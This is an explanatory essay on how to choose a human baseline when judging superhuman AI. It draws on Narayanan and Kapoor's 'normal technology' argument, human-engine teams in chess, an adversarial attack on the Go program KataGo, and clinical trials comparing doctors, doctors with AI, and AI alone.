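# Tool-augmented humans as the baseline for judging superhuman AI

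## The argument and the four baselines it can mean

An AI system is superhuman at a task if it does the task better than the best humans. This definition doesn't specify which tools those humans can use. A doctor, for example, may diagnose from memory or with a medical database. Most skilled people now work with software all day, so comparing an AI system with a person who has none can overstate the system's advantage.

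Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, and Sayash Kapoor, his co-author on the book *AI Snake Oil*, made this point as part of a general argument about AI in *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay that the Knight First Amendment Institute published in April 2025. They argued against the view that AI will soon become a superintelligence, far more able than humans at almost everything. They call AI "normal" because they think it resembles electricity or the internet, in that it may transform the economy over decades and people can and should stay in control of it.

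Much of the essay concerns the slow spread of new technology and what governments should do about it. The comparison with humans takes up only a few paragraphs, and these hold two separate claims. One is about tools: the right comparison for an AI system is a person who also has AI. The other is about chance: in many fields luck sets a limit on performance, and skilled people have nearly reached it. (The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman had made a related argument about long-term strategy in 2022.)

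### The argument from tools

Laid out as premises, the argument goes like this:

1. What matters about AI is power, which Narayanan and Kapoor define as the ability to modify one's environment. Intelligence is the wrong thing to look at, because it has no good definition that works across species and does not fit on a single scale.
2. People get their power from knowledge and tools. Modern humans differ little in biology from their distant ancestors, yet they can alter the climate of the planet.
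3. AI is one of those tools.
4. A better AI system therefore also makes the people who use it more able.
5. So there is no useful sense of "intelligence" in which AI is more intelligent than people acting with its help.

Narayanan and Kapoor separate power from capability, which is roughly how well a system does the tasks it gets. They expect AI capabilities to keep rising indefinitely, and they want to prevent capable systems from then acquiring power. A system can easily be capable without having power. For example, a program that picks shares better than any fund manager has no power over the market until somebody gives it an account and money. Contests and exams measure capability, so if an AI system beats people with tools in such a contest, that is evidence against the conclusion in the list, but it does not show who will end up with power.

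The last step is the weak one. A person who has an AI system can always copy its answer. If copying takes no time or effort and the person knows when to do it, the two together do at least as well as the system alone, so the conclusion can hardly be false. It would hold even in chess, where, by Narayanan and Kapoor's own account, a human paired with a program can hardly do better than defer to it. But they treat chess as an exception to their view, so they must mean the stronger claim that the person adds something.

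The relevant quantity is the *human contribution*, which is the result of the human-AI team (a person or group working with an AI system) minus the result of the same system alone. It is zero when the person adds nothing and negative when the person makes the result worse, for instance by overruling correct answers. The argument from tools shows that people can draw on the machine's strengths, but it gives no reason to expect a positive contribution. Whether people also add strengths of their own has to be measured in each field.

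### The claim about chance

*Irreducible error* is the error left to the best possible predictor, given the information available. A fair coin is the simplest case: the best forecast is 50% heads, and no amount of computing improves on it. Narayanan and Kapoor think that many real-world tasks have a high irreducible error and that human performance is already close to the limit. They expect AI to leave people far behind, as it has in chess, in relatively few tasks, and they commit themselves to two predictions:

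- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at forecasting geopolitical events, such as elections.
- AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest.

The condition about self-interest narrows the persuasion prediction considerably. Narayanan and Kapoor object to earlier tests of AI persuasion, by Mary Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind, because the subjects had little or nothing to lose. In some tests, subjects only had to say whether they believed a claim. In others, they gave up a £20 bonus to charity, but people often donate without being persuaded to. By that standard, many persuasion experiments don't test the prediction. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 462*, reports one in which AI systems beat expert humans at shifting policy views and raising donations, but neither changing a policy view nor donating is clearly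 against a person's self-interest. The forecasting prediction is easier to check, and so far the results are close. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, found professional forecasters ahead of the ten best AI bots by a margin too small to be statistically significant.

Narayanan and Kapoor give little support for the limit itself. The study they cite, by Matthew Salganik and colleagues (2020), measured how predictable people's life outcomes are, which is a different task from predicting elections and even more different from persuasion. A high irreducible error also doesn't mean that people are near the limit. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Scott Alexander gives about a 70% chance that AI forecasters will go far beyond the best humans.

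Narayanan and Kapoor accept that speed is a real human limitation, and they use it to explain why machines dominate chess. They think it seldom matters elsewhere, because few jobs require long chains of fast calculation or very quick reactions. When a job does, such as controlling a nuclear reactor, engineers build a narrow automatic tool for the fast part and people stay in charge of the whole process.

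They also admit that the predictions are not yet precise, and that it is unclear how much slack to allow for minor human failings such as poor calibration in forecasting or limited patience in persuasion. A forecaster is well calibrated if the events to which she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. The slack matters because an AI system could win on exactly these points, and "meaningfully" is not defined by a number. One solution would be to correct the failings before the contest starts. A simple formula can adjust the forecasts of someone who is regularly overconfident, and a team of persuaders can work in shifts. The predictions allow humans both kinds of help, so if the AI system still won, poor calibration and tiredness could not explain the result.

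Narayanan and Kapoor infer from the two claims that AI will be much easier to control than a superintelligence would be, especially if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded. People could then rely largely on audits, monitoring and ordinary engineering safeguards such as fail-safes and restricted access, and this kind of control would make up a growing share of human work.

### Four baselines, one tax return

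"A person with tools" can mean several things, and the verdict on an AI system changes with the meaning. Take a tax adviser who prepares income tax returns. Suppose that an AI system, working alone from the clients' papers, gets 93 returns out of 100 right. The people it competes with might score as follows (all the numbers are invented):

| Baseline | Who prepares the returns | Right out of 100 |
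|---|---|---|
| Unaided human | The adviser with the papers, a pen and her memory | 60 |
| Human with ordinary software | The adviser with a tax program and the published rules | 90 |
| Human with the same AI | The adviser with the system that scored 93 alone | 95 |
| Institution with AI | An accountancy firm with that system, a second reader, old returns on file and a telephone | 98 |

The system beats the adviser by a wide margin when she works with a pen and by a narrow one when she uses her tax program. It loses to her when she can use the system as well. A newspaper could report any of these results accurately, but each would give readers a quite different idea of the system.

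The human contribution here is 95 minus 93, or two returns. It could easily have been negative. If the adviser had overruled the system wrongly more often than rightly, she might have scored 91, a contribution of minus two, and her clients would have done better with the system alone.

The baseline of ordinary software also changes over time. A *tool-augmented human* is a person or team using whatever software is normal in the field, and in a growing number of fields that includes AI. An adviser in 2026 is a different baseline from an adviser in 2020, so the comparison needs to state its date.

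The firm is harder to test than a single adviser because scores don't capture much of what its staff do, such as calling a client about a missing receipt or taking responsibility for the result. If power is what matters, institutions are still the natural comparison, because firms and governments cause much of the change in the world that Narayanan and Kapoor have in mind. Their two predictions, however, are about individuals and teams performing single tasks.

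Narayanan and Kapoor use more than one baseline. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, the argument from tools is about "people acting with the help of AI", which matches the baseline of the adviser with the same AI. Their forecasting prediction is about trained humans, "particularly teams of humans", and especially teams with "simple automated tools". This covers everything from the adviser with her pen to a group of advisers with spreadsheets, none of whom needs advanced AI.

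A system can pass one of these tests and fail the other. In the tax example, 93 against 90 would count against a prediction modelled on the forecasting one, while 93 against 95 is consistent with the argument from tools.

The mention of simple tools follows from the claim that people are already close to the limit. If they are, a better tool can add almost nothing, and a spreadsheet should serve a forecasting team about as well as the most advanced language model. The simple-tools test is therefore the harder one for Narayanan and Kapoor to pass. Suppose an AI system clearly beats a trained team with spreadsheets, and the team then catches up by using the same system. That result would be consistent with the argument from tools, but it would refute the claim about the limit, because the team's improvement would show that it had not been close to the limit with spreadsheets.

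### What changed in 2025 and 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor have since restated both claims. *At a glance*, a list of their main essays, includes two of the later texts among the foundational ones: a guide to the original essay and a keynote by Narayanan.

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply to Scott Alexander, a co-author of the early-superintelligence scenario *AI 2027*. Alexander had objected that evolution never selected humans for good Brier scores, and he saw no reason why human brains should have reached the maximum possible forecasting ability. The Brier score is the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, counted as 0 or 1, so lower is better.

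Narayanan and Kapoor answer that their argument was never about biology, since a time traveller from the savannah could not predict an election either. They explain that the irreducible error can change over time. Better polling lowers it, and forecasters can learn to make better use of the data, perhaps with the help of research done with AI. Progress in AI can therefore improve both human and AI forecasts. They also think forecasting differs from chess because large amounts of computation bring no decisive advantage, since a trained team of experts with relatively simple tools can come close to the best possible accuracy.

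This answers the objection from evolution, but Alexander could still ask, without appealing to biology, how close today's best team, using today's tools, comes to the best possible forecast. Once the limit moves with data and training, one year's answer does not carry over to the next. The guide, published in the newsletter AI as Normal Technology, also leaves the choice of baseline open. It counts AI among the tools that make humans capable in one paragraph, then bases its case on simple tools in the next.

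The guide also changes the theory's emphasis. Its summary of the thesis mentions neither forecasting nor persuasion. It now centers on the claim that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, so people have many chances to intervene, and many of the limits on AI's power lie outside the systems themselves. Most of this argument could hold even if Narayanan and Kapoor's predictions about forecasting and persuasion were both wrong. But they still list among their basic premises that superintelligence is "incoherent or impossible depending on how it is defined", and the comparison with tool-using humans is a large part of their argument for that premise.

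The argument changed more a year later, in *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan's (2026) keynote at the International Conference on Machine Learning in Seoul. The keynote uses the weather as its example of a limit and does not mention elections or persuasion. Chaos makes a precise forecast a year ahead impossible for any intelligence, and Narayanan holds that a surprising number of tasks are similar and that people are already more or less at the limit in them. The weather is a safe example of a limit, but it is little help in locating the limit in other tasks, such as how much better forecasts of next month's election could get.

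In the transcript in AI as Normal Technology, Narayanan describes a race between people augmented by AI and AI systems acting alone. He thinks people can win it, and he calls the goal "co-superintelligence". In the 2025 version of the argument, AI could not come out ahead of people with AI in any useful sense of the word "intelligence", but in 2026 Narayanan allows that staying ahead may become impossible in some distant future. He means winning partly in a political sense, since he wants laws and policies that keep AI from owning and running companies. Such laws could preserve human power even in fields where people no longer contributed anything to performance.

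Narayanan compares the knowledge worker of the future to a crane operator. The crane does all the lifting, and the operator decides what goes where. The operator would add nothing to a test of lifting strength but is needed on a building site. Narayanan similarly divides a software engineer's job into deciding what to build, writing the code, and delivering software the engineer can take responsibility for. AI speeds up writing the code, which was perhaps a third of the work even before AI. How much a person contributes therefore depends on how much of the job the test covers. In the tax example, the 93 correct returns were prepared from papers somebody else had already collected, so the test didn't cover that part of the job.

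Narayanan also separates a floor, what AI can do on its own, from a ceiling, what people can do with it. The gap between them is the human contribution, and he expects the ceiling to rise only if people work at raising it. He spends about ten hours a week learning new topics and trying new ways of working. He also warns of a "dependence spiral", in which people hand a task to AI before they have mastered it and then lose what little skill they had.

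## Chess and Go: what became of human-computer teams

Chess has the longest record of what a person adds to a machine, because chess players have worked with strong programs for longer than most professions. That record starts soon after May 1997, when IBM's computer Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. Kasparov responded by proposing *advanced chess*, in which both players may consult a computer during the game.

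### From advanced chess to freestyle

Kasparov played the first match between human-computer teams against Veselin Topalov in León, Spain, in June 1998, and it ended 3–3. A month earlier he had beaten Topalov 4–0 at rapid chess without computers. In a 2010 essay for the *New York Review of Books*, Kasparov explained that the machine had cancelled out his advantage in calculating tactics. Two short matches are little evidence, but they suggest that a shared tool narrows the gap between the people who use it. They don't show how much the humans contributed, because no computer played alone.

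*Freestyle* tournaments allowed any combination of people and machines. The best known took place on the Playchess server in 2005. According to ChessBase's *Dark horse ZackS wins Freestyle Chess Tournament* (2005), two amateurs won, Steven Cramton (rated 1685) and Zackary Stephen (rated 1398). They used three computers and beat teams of strong grandmasters (players with the highest title in chess).

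Ratings show how surprising this was. On the usual Elo scale, as Glickman (2025), in *Rating competitors in games with strength-dependent tie probabilities*, explains, 1500 is average and 2500 is world class. The expected score of player A against player B, counting a draw as half a point, is

1 / (1 + 10^(−(A's rating − B's rating)/400)).

By this formula, a grandmaster rated 2500 would score about 99% against Cramton if neither had a computer.

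Kasparov concluded that how people work with a machine can matter more than how well they play. A weak player who used a machine well could beat a strong player who used one badly, and could also beat a strong computer on its own. The tournament offers some support for the last point. ChessBase's *Hydra misses the quarter-finals of Freestyle tournament* (2005) reported that two machines running the program Hydra, one with 16 processors and one with 32, were eliminated before the quarter-finals. But the amateurs, Cramton and Stephen, used different software, so measuring their contribution would have required entering their three computers without them.

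Later tournaments came a little closer to this comparison. The correspondence grandmaster Arno Nickel, who took part in the third event in June 2006, reported that three copies of Rybka, an *engine* (a program that evaluates positions and picks moves), reached the tie-breaks playing without human help, but none advanced. A grandmaster with an engine went out at the same stage. Rybka's programmer, Vasik Rajlich, won the event.

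A year later, a 32-processor machine playing on its own finished first in a field of 112 in the stage before the final, according to ChessBase's *Mission Control takes over in Freestyle Tournament* (2007). It came sixth in the final. Nickel's *Rajlich wins Sixth PAL/CSS Freestyle Tournament* (2007) reports that Rajlich won again, this time with his wife Iweta, an International Master. The best team therefore still finished ahead of the best lone machine, though Rajlich was an unusual human partner because he knew his engine's inner workings.

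After that, losses became rare. In *Draws are getting cheaper, are 15W enough?*, a post on a computer chess forum, the freestyle player Ozymandias describes reaching the top by 2012 and then losing only one game in more than a hundred. In a later event, only a couple of games among the top 20 players ended in a legitimate loss, a draw rate above 99%.

### Correspondence chess today

Correspondence chess has a longer and better documented record. Players send their moves by post or through a server and may have weeks for a single move. The International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) runs the world championship and generally allows engines, so nearly every serious entrant uses one.

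Before engines were useful, correspondence chess tournaments had clear winners. Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship in the 1960s with twelve more wins than losses, three points ahead of the field. Jon Edwards recalls this in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* (2023) while describing his own victory in the 32nd championship, where he needed only two wins, one of them due to an opponent's clerical error.

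The table below shows the trend. The figures for the first three finals come from Nickel (2015), *Correspondence Chess*, an open letter asking the ICCF to address the draws. Those for the last two come from Tani (2025, 2026), both titled *Report of the Title Tournament Commissioner*.

| World final | Started | Finished games | Share drawn |
|---|---|---|---|
| 26th | June 2010 | 135 | 81.5% |
| 27th | June 2011 | 136 | 88.2% |
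| 28th | June 2013 | 121 (15 still running in June 2015) | 90.1% |
| 33rd | November 2022 | 136 | 92.6% |
| 34th | December 2024 | 54% of all games, by August 2026 | 100% |

Even the 92.6% draw rate for the 33rd final understates how often play led to a draw, because the only ten wins came about when one competitor, the former world champion A. S. Dronov, died suddenly. The other 126 games were draws, and ten players shared the title. For the 34th final, the federation wanted 17 players but found only 15 who had qualified and were willing to play.

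Draws are also the usual result outside the finals. Glickman puts the draw rate between top-rated correspondence players at about 95%, and *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) gives a rate of around 98% for many tournaments.

Lower-rated correspondence players draw less often, although the rules allow them to use engines too. Glickman examined 149,731 games between players whose ratings were 50 points apart, and found that the chance of a draw rose steadily with the players' average rating. He thinks higher-rated players are more likely to use strong engine analysis. If so, a correspondence rating now partly measures how well someone uses the software, or how good their computer is.

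### Two readings of the draws

One reading is that people no longer add anything. In ICCF's *Prediction Criterion System* (2024), Marjan Šemrl, a member of an ICCF working group, writes that correspondence chess had become a matter of copying the position into a program, walking the dog for a few hours and sending off the engine's move. A game between two people who play this way is in effect a game between two engines.

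The other reading is that there is nothing left to gain. Most experts believe that chess is a draw if neither side makes a serious mistake, though nobody has proved it. If they are right, once engines have removed the serious mistakes, a team will get the same result with a brilliant human partner as with a useless one, so results can't show whether the human helped. Matches between engines support this reading, since they too produce few wins. According to The Spectator, the Top Chess Engine Championship starts its games from risky, unbalanced openings to avoid a run of draws.

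Both readings can be true, and Edwards gives evidence for each. He describes a game in which engines of the time preferred a line that won a pawn but led to a dead draw. He found another move that led to an endgame he could win, too far ahead for the engines to detect. In 2017 he beat the reigning Russian correspondence champion with a new idea at move 12 that he had thought of himself and then checked by computer. The human contribution was clearly positive in those games. Edwards says that everything changed when much stronger engines based on neural networks arrived. He sees people's main remaining hope in exploiting small advantages through long manoeuvres in positions where the pawns are fixed.

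Edwards's example from the 32nd final shows how a person can have an idea and still gain nothing from it. He wanted to lure an enemy pawn forward, one square at a time, until he could break through on the other side of the board. After more than 40 moves of manoeuvring, the pawn had advanced part of the way. He believed he could force it further, but this would have taken more than 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and a player can then claim a draw, so he tried something else and drew.

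When a top game has a winner now, human error is often the cause. A contributor to *ELO rating*, a discussion on the chess site Lichess, counted 136 draws and one decisive game in the 2024 Candidates' tournament, one stage below the final. The loser of that game blundered with a move that was not among the engine's top five suggestions. These results, together with the clerical error that helped Edwards win his title, suggest that humans usually contribute nothing and occasionally make the outcome worse.

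The draws alone don't show how much of the zero is due to the people and how much to the game. A better experiment would start from unbalanced openings and play each one twice, with the sides swapped, between a human-AI team and the same engine alone. If the team scored more than half the points, the person would be adding something. In November 2025 the ICCF started a tournament with unbalanced openings. One of the players, Harvey Williamson, looked forward to an event where 99% of the games would not be draws, in the forum thread *ICCF tries to value draws*, opened by Jouni (2025). But every entrant is a person with an engine, so the results can show how the players compare with each other but not whether any of them improves on the engine alone.

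Other reforms reward new skills, such as predicting the opponent's moves. Under the system that Šemrl devised, players enter their predictions in advance and get a point for each correct one. These points then break ties. When the working group reported, all the games in the test event had ended in draws, but the prediction scores separated the players. The federation presents this as the return of the human factor, but it changes the contest, since guessing an opponent's move is not the same skill as finding the best one.

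The older games may be more useful than the draws for choosing a baseline. Edwards used a modern engine to check his best games from the years before strong engines, and almost all of them contained serious errors. He had played them with books and days to think about each move, which is close to the "simple tools" baseline that Narayanan and Kapoor use for forecasting. In chess, which they treat as an exception, that baseline was far from the limit. The players could not have known this at the time, because the errors became visible only once there were stronger engines. A field may therefore have a lot of room for improvement even when its experts see few mistakes in each other's work.

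### How far speed explains it

Narayanan and Kapoor attribute machines' dominance at chess to speed. If they are right, we can learn little from chess about slower kinds of work. The natural test is to make the machine look at fewer positions and see whether it plays worse.

AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, started with only the rules of chess and learned by playing against itself. David Silver and colleagues reported in *Science* in 2018 that it had played 1,000 games against Stockfish 8, a leading conventional engine, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing the rest. AlphaZero searched only about 60,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 60 million, but its neural network judged positions well enough to concentrate the search on a few promising moves.

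AlphaZero's opponent searched a thousand times as many positions, but that was not enough to win. However, AlphaZero ran on special chips and did much more arithmetic for each position, so its computer was not the slower one. It also searched 60,000 positions a second, far more than a person can.

Anian Ruoss and colleagues at Google DeepMind removed the search in *Grandmaster-Level Chess Without Search* (2024). They collected 10 million games from Lichess and used Stockfish 16 to score the legal moves in their positions, which gave about 15 billion scores. They then trained a network with 270 million parameters (adjustable numbers) to predict these scores. To choose a move, the network rates each legal move once, and the program plays the highest-rated one without working through any replies.

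The network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on Lichess, but only 2299 against other programs there. A rating of 2895 is grandmaster level on Lichess, whose ratings are not interchangeable with those of the chess federations. Blitz allows only a few minutes for the whole game, which leaves people little time to calculate, so the result doesn't show that the network could beat a grandmaster in a long game.

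Later in 2024, Daniel Monroe and the team behind the open engine Leela Chess Zero reported a network that matched this playing strength with about a thirtieth of the computation. Also that year, John Schultz and colleagues at Google DeepMind gave a language model a limited search. It played at grandmaster level while considering roughly as many moves per decision as a human grandmaster does, which is the most direct evidence against the speed explanation.

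Speed did matter during training. AlphaZero played about 44 million games of chess against itself in nine hours. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would play about 219,000. The network without search had never played at that pace, but it had learned from billions of evaluations by a very fast engine.

The speed explanation therefore holds only if it includes the speed of learning, and that version no longer makes chess a special case. Fast practice could also help in slow jobs if a machine can try the task millions of times and easily find out whether it succeeded. Chess meets that condition, but many kinds of work do not, because a real attempt takes months or because nobody agrees on what counts as success.

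### Go: the weakness that people found with a computer

Go is a board game in which two players place stones to surround territory and capture each other's groups. DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest players in the world, 4–1 in March 2016. In May 2017 it beat Ke Jie, then ranked first, 3–0. At the same event it also beat a team of five Chinese professionals who discussed their moves with each other.

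In a 2023 article in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, Minkyu Shin and colleagues analysed more than 5.8 million moves made by professional Go players over 71 years. They found that players made better decisions and tried more new moves after AlphaGo appeared. Part of what professionals know today therefore came from computers, even when they play without one.

In late 2022, Barak and Edelman wrote in *AI will change the world, but won’t take it over* that people seemed entirely "unnecessary" in chess and Go, and that even the best players could not compete meaningfully with software on an ordinary laptop. This was right for normal play, but within a few months an amateur was beating a leading Go program almost every time.

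The method came from Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues, in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2023). They froze KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, so that it could no longer learn, and trained a second program, the *adversary*, solely to beat it. While planning its moves, the adversary could use KataGo's own network to predict KataGo's replies. Training the adversary took less than 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

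The adversary won more than 97% of its games against KataGo at settings where KataGo is stronger than any human. It won by exploiting a specific weakness rather than by playing good Go. It built a small group of stones, let KataGo surround the group with a large ring, and then surrounded the ring from outside. KataGo seems to misjudge groups that form a closed loop, and it treated the ring as safe until it was too late to save it, though a competent human player would have seen the danger.

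The trick was simple enough for a person to learn. Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur and one of the researchers, studied the adversary's games, then played 15 games against a KataGo-based program without computer help and won 14. The attack also worked against other Go programs it was not designed for, so the flaw was not unique to KataGo.

Programmers then tried to repair it. Tom Tseng and colleagues, in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024), tested three defences, and trained a fresh adversary against each:

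- KataGo's developers had added hand-made examples of the ring position to its training. The new adversary won 91% of its games against the updated program.
- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against an adversary and training a new adversary against the result, for nine rounds. A final adversary still won 81%.
- They trained a Go program from scratch with a different kind of network, a vision transformer, in case the old design was to blame. The adversary won 78%.

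Some of the defences stopped the known attacks but failed against new ones, most of which were again variations on the ring. This is discouraging for the defenders, since they knew what type of mistake to look for and could generate as many training games as their computing resources allowed.

The case favours Narayanan and Kapoor in one respect. People with a tool beat KataGo, which was far better than any of them at ordinary play, and the tool needed much less computing power than KataGo did. KataGo's good results against professionals had not revealed the flaw, because professionals try to play well and have no reason to build strange rings of stones. An amateur who had seen the adversary's games could beat KataGo even though it was superhuman by the professional baseline.

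But the adversary that did the searching was itself an AI system. The researchers chose the goal and set up the training, and Pelrine turned the adversary's games into a method he could use by hand. An AI system could in principle have been given the same goal, so the result doesn't show that the human contribution was necessary. The attackers also needed a frozen copy of their opponent to practise on for millions of moves, which Lee Sedol didn't have when he played AlphaGo.

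## Medical diagnosis: doctors, doctors with AI, and AI alone

Medicine has more direct tests than chess of whether people using an AI system do at least as well as the system alone. Several trials compare doctors without AI, doctors with AI and the AI alone on the same cases, and in most of them the AI alone scored highest.

### When overriding helps

Suppose that every case has one right answer and that the doctor sees the AI's answer before she settles on her own. If she accepts it, the team is right whenever the AI is right. The results can differ only when she overrides the AI. She may then rescue a case that it got wrong or spoil one that it got right. (She may also replace one wrong answer with another, which changes nothing.) This gives a formula:

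team accuracy = AI accuracy + share of cases rescued by overriding − share of cases spoiled by overriding

The last two terms are the human contribution. If an AI system is right in 90 of 100 cases, and the doctor corrects 5 of its errors but changes 12 of its right answers to wrong ones, the team is right in 90 + 5 − 12 = 83 cases.

This doctor makes the result worse even though she corrects half of the AI's ten errors and wrongly overrules only about one in eight of its right answers, because the AI gives nine times as many right answers as wrong ones. To improve on this system, she would have to correct a share of its errors more than nine times as large as the share of right answers she overrules. In general, if the AI's accuracy is *a*, the ratio of the first share to the second must be greater than *a*/(1 − *a*), which is 1 for a system that is right half the time and 99 for one that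 is right 99% of the time.

The same doctor can therefore improve a weak AI's results and worsen a strong one's. If the AI were right in only 70 cases, the doctor in the example would correct 15 of its errors and overturn about 9 of its correct diagnoses, so the team would be right in about 76.

The formula also shows why adding a doctor may not improve on the AI's diagnoses. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) argues that this depends on whether the doctor and the AI err on the same cases. If they do, the doctor can't correct the AI's mistakes. The team is sure to do at least as well as the AI only if the doctor knows when to defer to it or copies all its answers.

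### GPT-4 and fifty doctors

In late 2023, Goh, Gallo and colleagues gave 50 American doctors an hour to work through up to six written cases, all based on real patients (*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, 2024). Half of the doctors could use their normal resources, such as Google and the medical reference site UpToDate. The other half also had GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model.

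Graders who didn't know where an answer came from awarded points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, the final diagnosis and sensible next steps. The median score was 74% for doctors with normal resources and 76% for doctors with GPT-4, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone had a median score of 92%, 16 points higher than doctors using it.

Goh and colleagues suggest that the doctors may not have known how to prompt the model. The researchers had refined their own prompt over several rounds, while 16 of the 25 doctors in the GPT-4 group had never used the chatbot, had tried it only once or used it less than once a month. But the review *Augmentation or erosion?* points out that the trial didn't measure why the doctors failed to benefit. They may also have clung to their first ideas or dismissed correct suggestions.

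The scoring may have favoured the model too. A doctor short of time writes brief notes, while a chatbot can quickly fill in every box. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) makes this point about a different evaluation, in which a model could list every textbook test and precautionary referral in a single response. The size of the gap is also uncertain, since GPT-4 worked through only six cases, three times each. Its lead over the doctors with normal resources was 16 points in the statistical analysis, with a 95% confidence interval from 2 to 30.

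### Microsoft's orchestrator and doctors without a search engine

Nori, Daswani and colleagues at Microsoft report a much larger gap in *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025). They turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The doctor or AI system starts with two or three sentences about a patient, then asks questions and orders tests before committing to a diagnosis. Each test adds to the cost. A language model with the full case file supplies the answers and makes up plausible results for tests that the file doesn't mention.

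Microsoft's own entrant, the MAI Diagnostic Orchestrator, is a *scaffold*, a program that gives a language model tools, steps and helper agents. It makes one model play a panel of five doctors. One keeps a list of likely diseases, for example, another looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis, and another objects to expensive tests of little use. With OpenAI's o3 model, it reached 85.5% accuracy in its best setting and 79.9% in a cheaper setting that cost about $2,400 a case. The 21 doctors in the comparison averaged 19.9% at $2,963 a case, which is the basis for Microsoft's headline claim of four times the doctors' accuracy.

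These doctors had a median of 12 years' experience, but all were generalists, and they spent less than 12 minutes on the average case. Nori and colleagues told them not to use search engines, language models or any other online source, with good reason, because the original cases are on the internet and a search could have turned up the answer. But this made the doctors unaided humans, the weakest of the four baselines. They also had no colleagues to consult, although the AI had a simulated panel of them. In their normal work, the doctors could have looked things up, asked a colleague or sent the patient to a specialist.

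The headline figure of "four times" therefore compares an AI system and its scaffold with generalists working from memory, often outside their field, and not with normal medical practice. Nori and colleagues acknowledge this and ask whether a hospital team of generalists and specialists would be the right comparison. The study can't show how such a team would have done, but some of the gap would probably remain, since the best single doctor reached 41% accuracy and o3 reached 78.6% without the scaffold.

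The study also had no group of doctors using the orchestrator, so it doesn't show how much they would contribute. None of the patients were healthy, so it couldn't measure how often the system would find a disease that wasn't there.

### Trials with all three results

Two more trials from 2025 did test the AI alone. *Toward a test of medical AI superintelligence* (2026), a comment in *Nature Medicine*, gives their results in a supplementary table. McDuff and colleagues at Google tested 20 doctors on *New England Journal* cases and counted an answer as right if the true diagnosis was among the ten suggested. Goh and colleagues tested 92 doctors on *management*, which means deciding what to do for a patient rather than naming the disease.

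In the management trial, doctors with GPT-4 scored almost the same as GPT-4 alone. Jonathan Chen, one of the researchers, told Stanford University (2025) that he had said for years that a human plus a computer would do better than either alone. He said the study gave people reason to think about this more critically.

The table puts these results next to three trials from 2026. The scores measure different things, so only comparisons within a row mean much.

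| Trial | Without AI | With AI | AI alone | Human contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis | 74% | 76% | 92% | −16 |
| McDuff and colleagues, ten suggestions | 44.4% | 51.7% | 59.1% | −7.4 |
| Goh and colleagues, management | 35.7% | 43.0% | 43.7% | −0.7 |
| Everett and colleagues, AI answers first | 75% | 85% | 87% | −2 |
| Everett and colleagues, doctor answers first | 75% | 82% | 87% | −5 |
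| Chanda and colleagues, skin diseases | 70.8% | 82.6% | 87.5% | −4.9 |
| Roemer and colleagues, medical students | 32.4% | 77.5% | 71.6% | +5.9 |

Everett, Bunning and colleagues designed the first of the 2026 trials to fix what had gone wrong in 2023. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* used the same cases and scoring as the first Goh trial but changed the workflow. The doctor and a customised GPT-4 each analysed the case. The system then listed where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis and invited discussion. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, and others saw it afterwards.

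Both groups did clearly better than doctors with normal resources, and neither differed significantly from the AI alone. A better workflow thus removed most of the loss, although the AI alone still had the highest average (90% in the abstract, 87% in the results section). When the doctor went first, working with the AI raised the scores for the final diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases and lowered them in 8%.

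The AI's analysis was also less independent when doctors went first. In a sample of cases, it included all three of the doctor's diagnoses 48% of the time when the doctor went first, compared with 3% when the AI went first. Hearing her own ideas repeated can make a doctor more confident without giving her a second opinion.

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) gives enough detail to fill in the formula. In the study, 46 dermatology doctors answered multiple-choice questions, first unaided and then after seeing an answer and its sources from CORA, an AI system that searches the medical literature. The counts imply that CORA was right in 644 of the 736 decisions. The doctors corrected 31 of CORA's errors but answered wrongly in 67 decisions where CORA was right, so doctors with CORA were right in 644 + 31 − 67 = 608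 decisions, or 82.6%.

In 61 of the 67 spoiled cases, the doctor began with a wrong answer and failed to adopt CORA's right one, so most of the loss came from too little trust in the AI. But more trust would have caused other errors, because the doctors had trouble telling when CORA was wrong. When CORA gave a wrong answer, doctors who had begun with the right one kept it in 23 of 25 cases if they thought none of CORA's sources supported its answer, but in only 8 of 23 if they thought a source did.

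The students in the last row are the exception. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology* (Roemer, Schlicker and colleagues, 2026), 68 students diagnosed three cases of diseases that affect the joints or the immune system. Half used the web and other ordinary resources. The other half first answered that way, then put the case to ChatGPT with a prompt the researchers supplied, and could ask follow-up questions before answering again. ChatGPT was right in 73 of 102 answers. The students corrected 14 of its wrong answers but changed 8 of its right answers to wrong ones, which brought the team to 79.

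The whole advantage came from one case, a 20-year-old woman with rheumatoid arthritis. ChatGPT usually chose a form of arthritis that begins in childhood, and gave the right diagnosis to only 6 of the 34 students. Twenty-five students had been right before they consulted it, and 18 were right afterwards, some after questioning it about the age limit for the childhood disease. In the other two cases, ChatGPT was right 67 times out of 68, and the students who used it were right 61 times. With different cases, ChatGPT alone could easily have done better than the students who used it.

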